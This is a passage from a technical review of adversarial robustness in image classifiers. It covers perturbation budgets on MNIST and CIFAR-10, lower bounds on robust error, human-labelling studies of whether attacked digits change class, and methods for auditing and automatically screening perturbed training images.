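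|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 training images | ℓ∞ | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.3 | No |
| 60,000 training images | ℓ∞ | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.4 | Yes |
| Test images against training images | ℓ∞ | 0.812 | 0.406 | 0.4 | No |
| 10,000-image subset | ℓ∞ | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.4 | No |
| 10,000-image subset | ℓ2 | 3.03 | 1.52 | 2 | Yes |

An ℓ2 budget of 2 is enough to raise 25 black pixels to a brightness of 0.4, which could close the gaps in a 3 whose ends already come near the middle. Larger ℓ2 budgets also put more images in conflict. In the same subset, every image was within 10.18 of an image of another class, so at a budget of 5.09 every image conflicts with at least one other.

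Risse and colleagues concluded that a classifier must give up either accuracy or robustness once the perturbation budget reaches the full distance between two images, about 0.25 in ℓ∞ for CIFAR-10. The correct threshold is half that distance, because the classifier has to keep its prediction constant around both images.

### Why 0.5 is too large for any classifier

Once the ℓ∞ budget reaches 0.5, an attack can turn any image of any digit into the same uniform grey image that Mądry and colleagues described, because every pixel value between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of the grey value, 0.5.

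A classifier assigns one label to that square, and the label matches the original only for images of one class. Its robust accuracy therefore can't exceed the share of the most common class, regardless of the network's size or training method. On MNIST the most common class is the digit 1, so the limit is about 11%. In a task with two equally common digits, the limit is 50%.

If an image contains only pure black and pure white, an attack that changes each pixel by less than 0.5 leaves every white pixel above 0.5 and every black pixel below it, so rounding recovers the original exactly. Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, proved a version of this for a simple statistical model. Each of two classes has a black-and-white template, and each pixel of an image matches its class template with the same fixed probability, above one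 half. The best robust classifier rounds the image and picks the template that matches more pixels. Its error rate is the same at every budget below 0.5 as with no attack, and jumps to one half once the budget reaches 0.5.

For example, let the two templates differ in three pixels, and let each pixel agree with its template 80% of the time. The classifier errs when at least two of the three disagree:

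$$0.2^3+3\times0.8\times0.2^2=0.104$$

So it gets 10.4% of images wrong at a budget of 0, still 10.4% at 0.49, and 50% at 0.5.

MNIST is close to this model but has some grey pixels, so its closest pair already conflicts at 0.369. Even in the model, a feasible budget doesn't guarantee that digits stay legible. At 0.49, an attack can leave the strokes at 0.51 and the background at 0.49. A person would probably see a blank grey square, although rounding the pixels would recover the digit exactly.

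### Counting the errors no classifier can avoid

Class separation shows whether any pair conflicts, but a single conflict among 60,000 images hardly matters. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) calculates how much the conflicts reduce accuracy in total. It does this by applying optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost, to the images of two classes.

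Moving an image of a 3 onto an image of a 7 costs 0 if the two are within 2ε of each other, because attacks on them can then meet, and costs 1 otherwise. Let C be the lowest average cost of pairing all the 3s with all the 7s. If both classes are equally common, their theorem states that

$$C=1-2\,\text{(lowest possible error rate under attack)}$$

With a finite set of images, this becomes a matching problem. The example below uses three images of a 3 and three of a 7, with invented ℓ∞ distances between them.

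| | Seven P | Seven Q | Seven R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three A | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Three B | 0.79 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Three C | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

With a budget of 0.4, attacks on two images can produce the same image if the originals are at most 0.8 apart, as are A and P, A and Q, and B and P. Under attack, a classifier must get at least one of A and Q wrong, and at least one of B and P. These two pairs share no image, so it makes at least two errors on the six images. Two errors are enough, because every conflicting pair includes A or P, and a classifier that misclassifies those two can get the other four right. The lowest possible error rate is therefore one third. The formula gives the same rate, because two of the three 3s move at zero cost, so C is also one third.

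The histogram of nearest distances would make the problem look worse than it is. Four of the six images, A, B, P and Q, have a neighbour within 0.8, but the classifier needs to get only two wrong. One odd-looking 3 that resembles many 7s adds many short distances to a histogram but causes only one error.

Bhagoji and colleagues did this calculation with 2,000 training images of a 3 and 2,000 of a 7. They computed all four million distances, marked those above 2ε, and used a standard algorithm to find the pairing with the fewest marked distances. In ℓ∞, the lower bound on the error was almost always 0 until the budget reached 0.5, where every image can be changed into the grey square and accuracy fell to 50%. Adversarial training on this two-digit task worked up to a budget of 0.4.

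In ℓ2 the conflicts begin earlier and build up gradually. The lower bound on error rose with the budget, and the adversarially trained network's error was above it. Beyond a budget of 3.8, training no longer converged. Bhagoji and colleagues suggested that at budgets this large, a large fraction of the perturbed images lay close to the boundary between the digits. This is plausible, but the gap between the network's error and the bound shows that the network was also failing on images that some other classifier could get right.

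Like class separation, the bound depends on how many images the calculation includes. A sample of 4,000 misses close pairs that a larger sample would contain, so it tends to underestimate the errors. The ℓ∞ result still helps to interpret the figure of 0.369, because it suggests that few images conflict at 0.4, at least between 3s and 7s, and that contradictory labels would do little harm to training at that budget. It doesn't suggest that the labels are right, because the calculation relies on the original labels, as robust accuracy does.

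### From two digits to ten

Pairing works for two classes, but with ten digits an attack can move three or more images to the same point. Papers from 2023 and 2024 extended the bound on the error rate to several classes. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, October 2025) then extended it to other loss functions, including the cross-entropy −log p that adversarial training usually minimises.

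Their method gives each image k a number ψₖ between 0 and 1, the lowest probability that the classifier assigns to the image's label under any attack within the budget. With N images of equal weight, the calculation is

$$\min_{\psi}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}-\log\psi_k\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\sum_{k\in A}\psi_k\le 1$$

for every group A of images from different classes that attacks can turn into one common image. The constraint holds because a classifier's probabilities for that common image can't add up to more than 1. Replacing −log ψₖ with 1 − ψₖ gives the older bound on the error rate.

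If attacks can turn a 4, a 7 and a 9 into the same image, the best the classifier can do on that image is to give each label a probability of one third, for a loss of log 3, about 1.10, and an error rate of two thirds. Considering only pairs would allow each label a probability of one half and give a loss of 0.69, which is a valid but weaker lower bound. When each pair among three images can be turned into a common image, all three may still have no common image under ℓ2. Under ℓ∞ they always have one, because three ranges of pixel values that overlap in pairs must all share a value.

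The number of groups grows quickly with the number of images, so García Trillos and García Trillos tested the method on only 50 images each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9. They considered groups of at most two or three images. Including groups of three raised the bound but made little difference at small budgets. In ℓ∞ the bound rose in steps, because distances between digits cluster around certain values. For the cross-entropy loss, their solver did not finish at large ℓ∞ budgets.

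The advance is mainly theoretical so far. A sample of 200 images contains only 15,000 pairs with different labels, compared with about 1.6 billion in the training set, so it is likely to miss the conflicts that appear first as the budget grows. On a larger sample, the method could separate the remaining training loss caused by contradictory labels from the loss caused by the network not having learned the task.

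### What networks can learn up to 0.4

Shaeiri and colleagues found that adversarial training on MNIST from random weights failed at ℓ∞ budgets above about 0.35, and the loss stayed high even on the training images. This threshold is close to half the class separation, which might suggest that contradictory labels caused the failure.

They showed that the starting point was the problem. Training worked when they took a network already trained at a budget of 0.3 and continued for five passes through the data at 0.4. It also worked when they started with a budget of 0 and raised it by 0.01 in each pass. The table shows accuracy on test images under a 200-step PGD attack.

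| Training | No attack | Attack at 0.3 | Attack at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 0.3 only | 98% | 91% | 15% |
| At 0.3, then at 0.4 | 98% | 94% | 90% |
| Gradual increase from 0 to 0.4 | 98% | 95% | 91% |

The same approach appeared to work at 0.5, where the network reached 80% under the kind of attack used in training. But a perturbation of that size can turn any digit into the same grey square, so accuracy against all allowed perturbations cannot exceed about 11%. When Shaeiri and colleagues reduced the step size and used 1,000 steps, accuracy dropped to 30%. An attack that followed the actual gradient instead of only its sign lowered it to between 14% and 20%. This is still above 11%, so even the strongest attack missed some perturbations that must exist.

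The network trained for 0.4 was much more robust. Stronger versions of PGD did not noticeably lower its accuracy, and it also passed tests with attacks that use no gradients. This is good evidence that a network can learn to return the original labels at 0.4, although the results at 0.5 are a reason to treat 90% as an upper estimate. People see a different digit in some images perturbed by 0.4, so whether the network should return the original labels is a separate question.

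The same problem affects a test that used an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 5, in which the network trained at 0.4 kept about 60% accuracy and the one trained at 0.3 kept 30%. The closest digits in the subset that Risse and colleagues measured are only 3.03 apart, so this attack can turn some real digits completely into other real digits. A network that keeps the original label is then wrong.

Shaeiri and colleagues also displayed perturbations of size 0.45 for two test digits. The attacks on both networks were directed at obscuring the digit, and the attack on the network trained for the larger budget erased it more precisely. Two examples can't show whether changed digits become more common as training succeeds, but they suggest that successful training may lead PGD to produce illegible images as well as images of a different digit.

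### Why half the separation doesn't protect the labels

All these methods compare only images in the dataset, so they miss other images that people would recognise as digits. A 3 redrawn as an 8 in grey strokes may be only 0.4 from the original, but the nearest 8 in the training set is 0.737 away because its strokes are nearly white. Risse and colleagues noted that turning one MNIST image into an image of another class almost always means flipping at least one pixel from nearly black to nearly white. They treated this distance as the change needed to alter the correct class, and on that basis considered robustness at 0.3 a reasonable expectation, but a smaller change can be enough because people can also read grey strokes.

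The distance from x to the nearest image of another class is an upper limit on ε*(x), provided that people agree with that image's label. Neither this distance nor half of it is a lower limit. The class-change distance may be well below 0.369 for a nearly closed 3 and above 0.369 for a wide-open 3.

Suppose somebody adds a faded copy of every MNIST image to the dataset, replacing each pixel value p with 0.3 + 0.4p. Black becomes 0.3 and white becomes 0.7, so no pixel changes by more than 0.3 and the digits should remain readable. Distances between faded images are 0.4 times the original distances, so the closest pair is now at most 0.295 apart. The largest budget that avoids a conflict is half that distance, or less than 0.15. It has fallen by more than half, even though the digits have the same shapes and people would give them the same labels.

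A budget of half the separation between classes guarantees that a classifier can learn all the inherited labels without contradiction. Yang and colleagues proved that if classes are at least 2r apart, assigning each image to the nearest class gives the original label for every perturbation within a budget of r. They concluded that accuracy and robustness need not conflict on standard datasets, and attributed the conflict seen in practice to current training methods. Zhang and colleagues used this idea to build a network with one hidden unit per training image, which compares a new image with all of them. The network has 100% certified accuracy on the training set, meaning that for every training image, a proof rules out any successful attack within the budget.

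On MNIST, that proof covers a budget of 0.3. Suppose an attack within this budget changes a 3 from the training set so that people see an 8. The changed image is at most 0.3 from the original 3 and, by the triangle inequality, at least 0.437 from every 8 in the training set. The network therefore classifies it as a 3, as the proof guarantees.

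## Testing with human labellers whether a digit has changed

The distances between MNIST images can't show whether a perturbed 3 still looks like a 3, so a person has to judge. In the main study of this kind, Tramèr and colleagues altered digits within a fixed perturbation budget and asked 40 people what they saw. Their results show how often a deliberate search can change a digit. Researchers can find out how often ordinary adversarial training does so only by having people label images from a training run.

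### Redrawing digits with an algorithm

The algorithm looks for a small class-changing perturbation by borrowing the shape of a real digit from another class. It uses no classifier. Tramèr and colleagues chose this design mainly because human labels are expensive, and one set of labelled digits can then serve to test many classifiers. To alter an 8, for example, the algorithm takes these steps:

1. It collects the training images with any label other than 8. Removing the 20% least typical images beforehand made the attack succeed more often.
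2. It makes transformed copies of them, with rotations of up to 20 degrees, shifts of up to 6 pixels, shears of up to 20% and changes in size of up to 50%.
3. It picks the copy closest to the 8 in the chosen norm.
4. It moves the 8 towards that copy.

The second step, alignment, matters because two digits with similar shapes can differ greatly pixel by pixel if one sits slightly to the left. It relies on the assumption that a modest rotation or shift doesn't change which digit people see. Tramèr and colleagues tested this assumption with human labellers and dropped the candidates that failed. Alignment takes minutes per image, which is far too slow for use inside a training loop.

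The last step depends on the norm. In ℓ∞, every pixel has its own allowance, so each one moves towards the target until it either arrives or has changed by ε. If t is the aligned target image, the new value of pixel i is

$$x'_i=x_i+\max\big(-\varepsilon,\;\min(\varepsilon,\;t_i-x_i)\big)$$

The algorithm also restricts the target digit, because some pairs gave more convincing results. For instance, it always turns a 1 into a 7 or a 4.

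An ℓ0 attack should change as few pixels as possible, and many differences between the 8 and its target are irrelevant. The algorithm keeps only the pixels that differ by more than 0.5 and groups them into patches by spectral clustering, which sorts points by how closely they are connected. It then tries every combination of patches. In one published example, an 8 and the nearest 3 differ in three patches, which gives eight combinations. Changing one patch is enough to turn the 8 into a 3, while another only thickens the bottom of the new digit.

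Asking a person to judge every combination would be slow, so Tramèr and colleagues used an image generator trained on digits to estimate how likely each candidate was as an image of the target digit. This halved the average number of changed pixels. The successful ℓ0 alterations changed 25.9 pixels on average, about 3% of the image.

### Redrawing digits by hand

The researchers also built an image editor that enforces the budget while a person changes individual pixels. One of them used it to alter 50 random test digits, each in whatever way seemed to change it most convincingly. A person can use techniques that the algorithm doesn't, such as fading a stroke just enough for a new one to stand out, and doesn't have to follow the shape of an existing MNIST digit.

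### What forty people saw

Each of the 40 evaluators classified 100 digits. Half were unmodified test images, and the rest were drawn at random from the altered images. An alteration counted as successful if it met the 70% standard for changing the digit.

All evaluators gave the same label to 98 of the 100 unmodified digits, and more than 90% agreed on each of the other two. Confusion about the altered digits therefore came from the alterations, not from careless labelling or poor handwriting.

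The table gives the published change rates. The intervals are calculated from the number of images, assuming that each rate for hand-edited digits is based on 50 images.

| Digits | Images | Changed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 100 | 0% | 0% to 4% |
| ℓ0, algorithm | 100 | 55% | 45% to 64% |
| ℓ∞ budget 0.3, algorithm | 100 | 21% | 14% to 30% |
| ℓ∞ budget 0.3, by hand | 50 | 26% | 16% to 40% |
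| ℓ∞ budget 0.4, algorithm | 100 | 37% | 28% to 47% |
| ℓ∞ budget 0.4, by hand | 50 | 88% | 76% to 94% |

At a budget of 0.3, the person did only slightly better than the algorithm, and the difference could easily be due to chance. At 0.4, the person changed more than twice as many digits. This may be because the larger budget lets a careful editor bring old and new strokes to nearly the same grey.

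### A discrepancy in the published counts

For the ℓ0 digits, Tramèr and colleagues report that 55 images changed to a different digit, 34 kept their original digit and 18 produced no consensus among the labellers. These counts add up to 107, although there were only 100 images.

An earlier account of the study by Jacobsen and colleagues gives 48 changed, 34 unchanged and 18 without consensus at the 70% threshold. These add up to 100, but the account's table of results lists a success rate of 55%. For the ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, the account gives 14 changed and 74 unchanged, which leaves 12 without consensus, but the table lists a success rate of 21%.

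Most likely, 55% and 21% count every image whose most common answer was a new digit, even if fewer than 70% of people gave it. Both papers use this looser rule elsewhere to choose which digits to test classifiers on. If that is right, the rate at 0.3 under the 70% standard is 14%, with an interval of roughly 8% to 22%, and the other seven images have no true class. The papers don't give enough detail to check the rates at 0.4 in the same way, but the hand-edited digits at that budget changed so often that the choice of rule probably matters little for them.

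The panels were also small. Forty people gave 50 answers each, for a total of 2,000 answers on at least 350 altered digits, so on average fewer than six people judged each digit. With five people, a 70% threshold requires at least four to agree.

### What the change rates measure

The share of wrong labels in adversarial training with PGD at 0.3 could be far lower than 21%. The algorithm that produced the 21% figure starts with a real digit of another class and is designed to reproduce it, while PGD is designed only to raise the classifier's loss.

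A better attack could change more than 21% of the digits. A successful alteration gives an upper limit on ε*(x) for that digit, but a failed one doesn't give a lower limit, because a better search might have succeeded. Judging by the algorithm's results alone, about a third of digits could be changed at 0.4, but the hand-edited digits show that the true share in this sample was at least 88%.

In general, for any attack with budget ε,

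$$\text{share of digits the attack changes}\;\le\;\text{share of digits with }\varepsilon^*(x)\le\varepsilon$$

This holds for PGD and for the search by Tramèr and colleagues, but it doesn't show that either rate is higher. Their study shows that the original label is not guaranteed to stay correct for most MNIST digits at a perturbation budget of 0.4, and for a sizeable minority at 0.3.

Rauter and colleagues later had ten people label 500 digits made with the same algorithm. The researchers concluded that the algorithm's labels were often unsuitable and used the most common human answer instead. They set no minimum level of agreement, so four votes out of ten could decide a label. This is a reasonable way to label every image, but the resulting labels don't show which images have no true class.

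### Attacked photographs in CIFAR-10

The closest thing to a human check of ordinary attacks is a study on CIFAR-10. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained a network that classified 73.71% of the test photographs correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They then tested whether people could still recognise the 2,629 attacked photographs that the network misclassified.

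Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 each labelled the same photographs from the test set. The researchers counted a photograph as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 photographs were invalid, 28% of those labelled and 7% of the whole test set. For 39% of the invalid photographs, most of the human labellers gave the same wrong label as the network, so these had in effect changed class. The others showed no clear object.

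Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated that people would classify 90.46% of the entire attacked test set correctly, and attributed the shortfall of nearly 10% to invalid images. However, people would have made some of these errors even without the attack. The estimate implies that people recognised about 64% of the 2,629 attacked photographs, and the researchers report that accuracy was 25% lower than on the unattacked versions. Whether that means a quarter less or 25 percentage points less, people must have misread more than a tenth of the same photographs before the attack. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, and some are hard to make out. MNIST barely has this problem, because people agree about nearly every unmodified digit.

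Other features of the study probably make the count of invalid images too low. A photograph counts as a valid horse if one of the three people confidently calls it a horse, even if the other two confidently call it a dog. The study also assumes, without checking, that people would correctly label the 7,371 attacked photographs that the network classified correctly. The count would therefore miss any image whose true class changed while the network's answer stayed the same.

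The labelling was not blind either, because the web page told participants to guess the perturbed image and showed them their score as they went. The 7% is a rough estimate, since there were three labellers, all from the team that trained the network.

Addepalli and colleagues treated perturbations of 8/255 as too small to affect the human label. That may be true for attacks on less robust networks. However, Bartoldson and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gaziv and others in which attacks misled people more easily if the attacked network had first been made robust. The MNIST evidence leaves open whether the same happens with digits, but if it does, wrong labels should become more common late in training.

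The study provides less evidence about training itself, because AutoAttack is stronger than the ten-step PGD attack that the researchers used to train their network. They show one photograph of a horse after the training attack, which a person could see as a horse, a dog or something in between. They describe this as preliminary, and a single picture shows that such images occur but not how often.

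### Human studies since 2024

In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) describes showing a lecture audience two photographs, each attacked with a budget of 8/255, along with a short list of possible classes. Most of the audience saw a road in the attacked photograph of a house and a mountain in the attacked photograph of the sea. This agrees with the CIFAR-10 result, but Fort had picked the two examples, and people in a lecture hall can influence each other.

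People can also confirm that an alteration has not changed an image's true class. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports a test in which six people classified photographs covered by geometric patterns, with 25 photographs at each level of difficulty. Their accuracy stayed above 93% at every level, so the original labels remained suitable.

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), Reznik, Sipper and colleagues generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust classifiers disagreed. Sixty people chose between the two classifiers' answers, with ten judgements per image. The majority view of the other participants predicted a person's choice about 85% of the time, while a classifier's answer predicted it no better than chance on images designed to make that classifier disagree with another. People can therefore agree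 on what an unusual image shows even where robust classifiers don't, which makes a human panel a sensible standard. The study gives no rate of class change because the images did not start out as labelled photographs.

Reznik and colleagues also describe a 2020 experiment in which Golan and others applied this idea to MNIST and CIFAR-10. When both classifiers were robust, people often could not recognise the resulting images. If people are asked to label attacked digits, some of the images will therefore probably show no digit.

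None of these studies used digits from an MNIST training run. But measuring the rate of wrong labels in such a run is not very difficult. It mainly requires saving the right images.

### Auditing a training run

The following procedure estimates how many inherited labels are wrong. It draws on the studies above and on *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), a guide to running online studies in which people judge whether images look altered.

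1. Save perturbed images at several points in training, for instance after the first pass through the data, halfway and at the end. They must be the images that the classifier trained on. Attacking the finished network afterwards produces different ones. Choose the originals at random, and use different originals each time.
2. Check the size of every perturbation against the original image. Fort found that a published attack with a nominal budget of 8/255 had reached as much as 160/255, because each round started from the already perturbed image. An audit of such images would blame the budget for what is really a programming error.
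3. Mix in an equal number of unmodified digits, in random order. No one should see both the original and the perturbed copy of the same digit.
4. Keep the labellers blind to the original label and to which digits are altered. The interface in *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities* (2020) showed people the original image first and then asked whether the perturbed one still matched its label. This makes it easy to see the expected answer in an ambiguous image.
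5. Offer the ten digits and two further answers, one for an unclear image and one for an image that shows no digit. The 2020 interface had similar options. Without them, people have to guess, and a smear can acquire a majority by accident.
6. Set no time limit. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) describes perturbations that misled people who saw an image only briefly but generally not those who could look for as long as they liked. A hurried mistake doesn't mean that the digit has changed.
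7. Decide on the threshold, the number of labellers and the grounds for excluding somebody before looking at any answers.

Fazlija and colleagues excluded anyone who failed at least two of six attention checks. Reznik and colleagues excluded 4 of 64 people, based on attention checks and other signs of carelessness, such as answering in under a second or giving different answers to the same image. On MNIST, researchers can do much of this screening with the unmodified digits, since an attentive person should label almost all of them correctly.

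A stroke at a pixel intensity of 0.3 on a black background may be obvious on one screen and invisible on another, so it helps to check first that each participant can see a faint grey line.

The results should give the share of images that changed to another digit, the share that kept their original digit and the share with no true class, separately for each point in training and for the unmodified digits. The same answers can be used to estimate the average mismatch from the lemma by Dong and colleagues. An image's mismatch is the share of people who don't see the original digit in it. One randomly chosen answer per image is enough for an unbiased estimate of the average.

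### How many people should judge each digit

A small panel can misclassify an image even if everybody answers honestly. Suppose half of all people see an 8 in a perturbed 3, so the image has no true class. A panel of five may by chance contain four people who see an 8. The table shows how often a panel would count an image as changed under the 70% rule.

| Panel | Votes needed | If 50% of people see the new digit | If 80% see it |
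|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 19% | 74% |
| 10 | 7 | 17% | 88% |
| 20 | 14 | 6% | 91% |

Ten labellers per digit is a reasonable compromise. For 300 perturbed digits and 300 unmodified ones, this would require 6,000 answers, or 60 people labelling 100 digits each.

Most of those answers would go to digits that nobody finds difficult, so it is cheaper to work in two stages. Three people label each image, and if all three see the original digit, the image counts as unchanged. Otherwise a new panel of ten judges it. An image in which at least 70% of people see a new digit passes the first stage by mistake only if all three labellers belong to the remaining 30%, which happens at most 2.7% of the time:

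$$0.3^3=0.027$$

The first stage needs only 1,800 answers. The unmodified digits should go through the same two stages so that the comparison is fair.

### How certain the rate can be

The result is still an estimate from a sample. If k of n images changed, the observed rate is p̂ = k/n, and the Wilson method gives a 95% interval of

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96$$

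If 21 of 100 sampled digits have changed, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for the share of changed digits runs from 14.2% to 30.0%. This interval accounts only for random variation in which digits were sampled. It doesn't account for the uncertainty from small panels of labellers, or for the different images that another training run might produce.

An audit may well find no changed digits at all. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding none in n images is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that remains plausible:

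$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If labellers find no changed digits in 300 images, the upper confidence limit on the rate of changed digits is about 1%, which still allows about 600 wrong labels in every pass through the MNIST training set. Two changed digits in 300 would raise the limit to about 2.1%. Lowering it to 0.1% takes roughly 3,000 images with no changes.

If the 300 images come from three points in training, each point has only 100, and even if none of those 100 digits has changed, the true rate at that point could still be as high as 3%. Pooling the images lowers the limit to 1%, but only for the average over the three points, which could hide a higher rate at the end of training. Someone who expects wrong labels to increase as the classifier improves should label more images from the last passes.

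Fazlija and colleagues warn against treating a non-significant difference between perturbed and unmodified digits as evidence that the perturbation is harmless, because a small study can easily miss a real difference. They recommend deciding in advance how large a difference would be acceptable and then testing whether the data rule out anything larger. An audit would set a tolerable rate of wrong labels, say 1%, and accept the perturbation budget only if the upper confidence limit on the measured rate is no higher than that.

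## Screening perturbed digits automatically

Human labellers can audit perturbed images to estimate how many inherited labels are wrong, but they can't check every image to find and correct the wrong labels. Tramèr and colleagues, for example, trained MNIST classifiers for ten passes through the data in batches of 100, which creates 600,000 perturbed images over 6,000 training steps. Having ten people label each image would require six million answers, and they would have to give them during training because the perturbations change with the classifier.

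A screen is a program that replaces the labellers. It takes the perturbed image, the original and the inherited label, and flags the image if the digit seems to have changed. A classifier's mistake is weak evidence of a changed digit, because PGD perturbations are all optimised to lower the probability of the label. The screen has to flag a 3 that has become an 8, but pass a speckled 3 that is still a 3 even though a classifier mislabels it. Ideally it would also detect images that no longer show any digit.

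### Lemma 4 and the limits of a perfect screen

A screen for perturbations that change a digit's class could use an ideal distance, under which an image of a 3 is always closer to other 3s than to any other digit. Tramèr and colleagues show in Lemma 4 that constructing this distance is as hard as classifying the digits perfectly, because one could then classify any image by finding the closest of ten stored images, one of each digit.

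The lemma does not rule out a useful screen that makes some mistakes or works only on close pairs of images. Adversarial training needs to compare a perturbed image only with its original, which has a known label and is at most ε away. The ten stored images would usually be much further than that from a new digit, so even a faultless screen for close pairs would not classify every digit.

The lemma does rule out a shortcut that needs no knowledge of digits. A screen has to get that knowledge from training images or from people, and MNIST is a poor source. Its images are centred, straightened and nearly black-and-white, so a screen trained on them gets few examples of 8s with faint grey strokes. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that, because of this uniformity, even an infinitely large version of MNIST might not contain their altered digits.

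### A second classifier

The simplest screen is another network, trained separately on unaltered digits, that flags an image when its prediction differs from the inherited label. Perturbations made for one network often fool another, so the screen will raise false alarms. If the attack targets the screen itself, all of its flags may be false alarms. In tests by Tramèr and colleagues, an undefended network kept the original label on 0% of digits attacked with PGD at 0.3. Adversarial training attacks the network being trained rather than the screen, so the false alarm rate should be lower, but how much lower depends on how well the perturbations transfer to the screen.

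The second network, which is undefended, also misses changed digits. Among the digits that people saw change, it agreed with people on 33% at a budget of 0.3 and 51% at 0.4. A screen would catch at least these shares, because it would also flag images that the network classified as some third digit. The percentages are imprecise because they seem to correspond to 7 of 21 images and 19 of 37.

An adversarially trained network would raise fewer false alarms, but it has learned to predict inherited labels, including wrong ones. Dong and colleagues' proposal to approximate the true label distribution with such a network's predictions has the same weakness. Their proof assumes a network that minimises the adversarial loss, which is calculated from the inherited labels.

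The source of the images heavily affects how much a classifier's disagreement with the original label means. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, tested five programs that alter a digit until a classifier misclassifies it. Each program produced 100 images from 5s in MNIST, and two people judged each image. The classifier disagreed with the original label on every image, so screening with it would have flagged them all.

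| Program | What it alters | People see a digit | Of those, still a 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLFuzz | Adds noise to the pixels | 100% | 99% |
| DeepJanus | Moves control points in a vector drawing of the digit | 100% | 93% |
| DeepXplore | Changes brightness, adds patches and squares | 81% | 92% |
| Sinvad | Edits a compressed code, then decodes it into an image | 100% | 58% |
| Feature Perturbations | Edits the early layers of an image generator | 99% | 54% |

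Among readable images, about 1 in 100 flags would be correct for DLFuzz and 42 in 100 for Sinvad. PGD, like DLFuzz, changes pixels directly, so its harmless perturbations may look more like DLFuzz's than Sinvad's. However, neither DLFuzz nor Sinvad limits its perturbations to an ℓ∞ norm of 0.3.

### Models of what digits look like

Riccio and Tonella tested two screens that use a generative model of digits to detect damaged ones. Both are based on variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a short code and rebuild it from that code. After training on MNIST, they rebuild ordinary digits more accurately than unfamiliar images. The first screen, SelfOracle, rejects an image if its reconstruction error exceeds a threshold that only 0.01% of ordinary digits should exceed. The second, DAIV, uses the threshold that best separates MNIST from pictures of clothing.

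Neither SelfOracle nor DAIV is useful for screening out changed digits. The two human judges agreed that 96 of Sinvad's images showed a digit, and about 40 of these no longer showed a 5. SelfOracle accepted all 96, and DAIV rejected two. Both models check only whether an image resembles some digit, so they should be expected to accept a 3 redrawn as a convincing 8.

The automatic validators also rejected readable images. Of the DeepXplore images, the judges agreed that 75 showed a digit and 18 did not. SelfOracle rejected 60 of the 75 readable images and passed all 18 unreadable ones, and DAIV did slightly worse. Riccio and Tonella blame backgrounds that were no longer black. PGD brightens the background too, so these validators would probably reject many harmless training images. Because automatic validators overlook changed labels, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues hired 364 people instead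 for their follow-up study, *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024).

A class-conditional model is better suited to the task, since it estimates how likely an image x′ is as an example of each digit c. With y as the inherited label, a screen can compare the best alternative with the original digit:

$$s(x')=\max_{c\neq y}\log p(x'\mid c)-\log p(x'\mid y)$$

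The screen flags the image when s is above a threshold. Tramèr and colleagues used a class-conditional likelihood to choose among candidate alterations, but left the final judgement to people. They also tested a generative classifier that Schott and colleagues had built for MNIST. This classifier agreed with people on only 14% of changed digits at a perturbation size of 0.3 and 18% at 0.4, less often than the ordinary network did. The likelihood may give too much weight to the bright strokes of the old digit, since a new stroke at 0.3 is closer to black than to white.

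The class given to a generator is not a reliable label for its output either. Maryam and colleagues gave a generator a target digit and varied its other input until a classifier misclassified the resulting image. Of the 67 images that both judges accepted as digits, only 42 showed the target digit. The search kept only misclassified images, so a random sample of the generator's output would probably match the target more often.

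### Nearest neighbours after alignment

A screen could instead find the real digits most similar to each perturbed image and flag the image if their label differs from its own. This simple version would fail at a budget of 0.3, because every perturbed digit is closer to its original than to any training image of another class. The screen would have to leave out the original and align the remaining images, as Tramèr and colleagues did in their search for altered digits.

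Alignment corrects a stroke's position but not its brightness, so a grey stroke still differs from a white one. Turning every pixel above 0.25 white would make a new stroke at 0.3 count as much as a white one, but it would do the same to background speckles at 0.3. Computation time is another obstacle. Tramèr and colleagues hadn't tried to speed up their alignment, but even at one minute per image, aligning 60,000 images once would take 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

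### Learned perceptual distance

Learned perceptual image patch similarity, or LPIPS, compares two images by the activations they produce in a trained network. In simplified form, with φₗ for the activations in layer l and wₗ for the weight of that layer, the distance is

$$d(x,x')=\sum_l w_l\,\|\phi_l(x)-\phi_l(x')\|_2^2$$

Earlier studies had found that LPIPS matches human judgements of similarity well. In 2022, Addepalli and colleagues tested whether it could separate class-changing from class-preserving perturbations on CIFAR-10. LPIPS failed to do so with a standard AlexNet, an image classifier trained without attacks. With an adversarially trained ResNet-18, which also has a different network design, LPIPS distances differed clearly between the two groups.

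This is encouraging, but nobody had labelled the perturbed photographs. Addepalli and colleagues instead grouped them by the network under attack, treating attacks on an adversarially trained network as class-changing and attacks on a normally trained one as class-preserving. Adversarial training makes a network less responsive to the kind of noise that fools normally trained networks, so its activations might separate the groups even if few photographs had changed class. The two networks also differ in design, and the published result is a plot without error rates.

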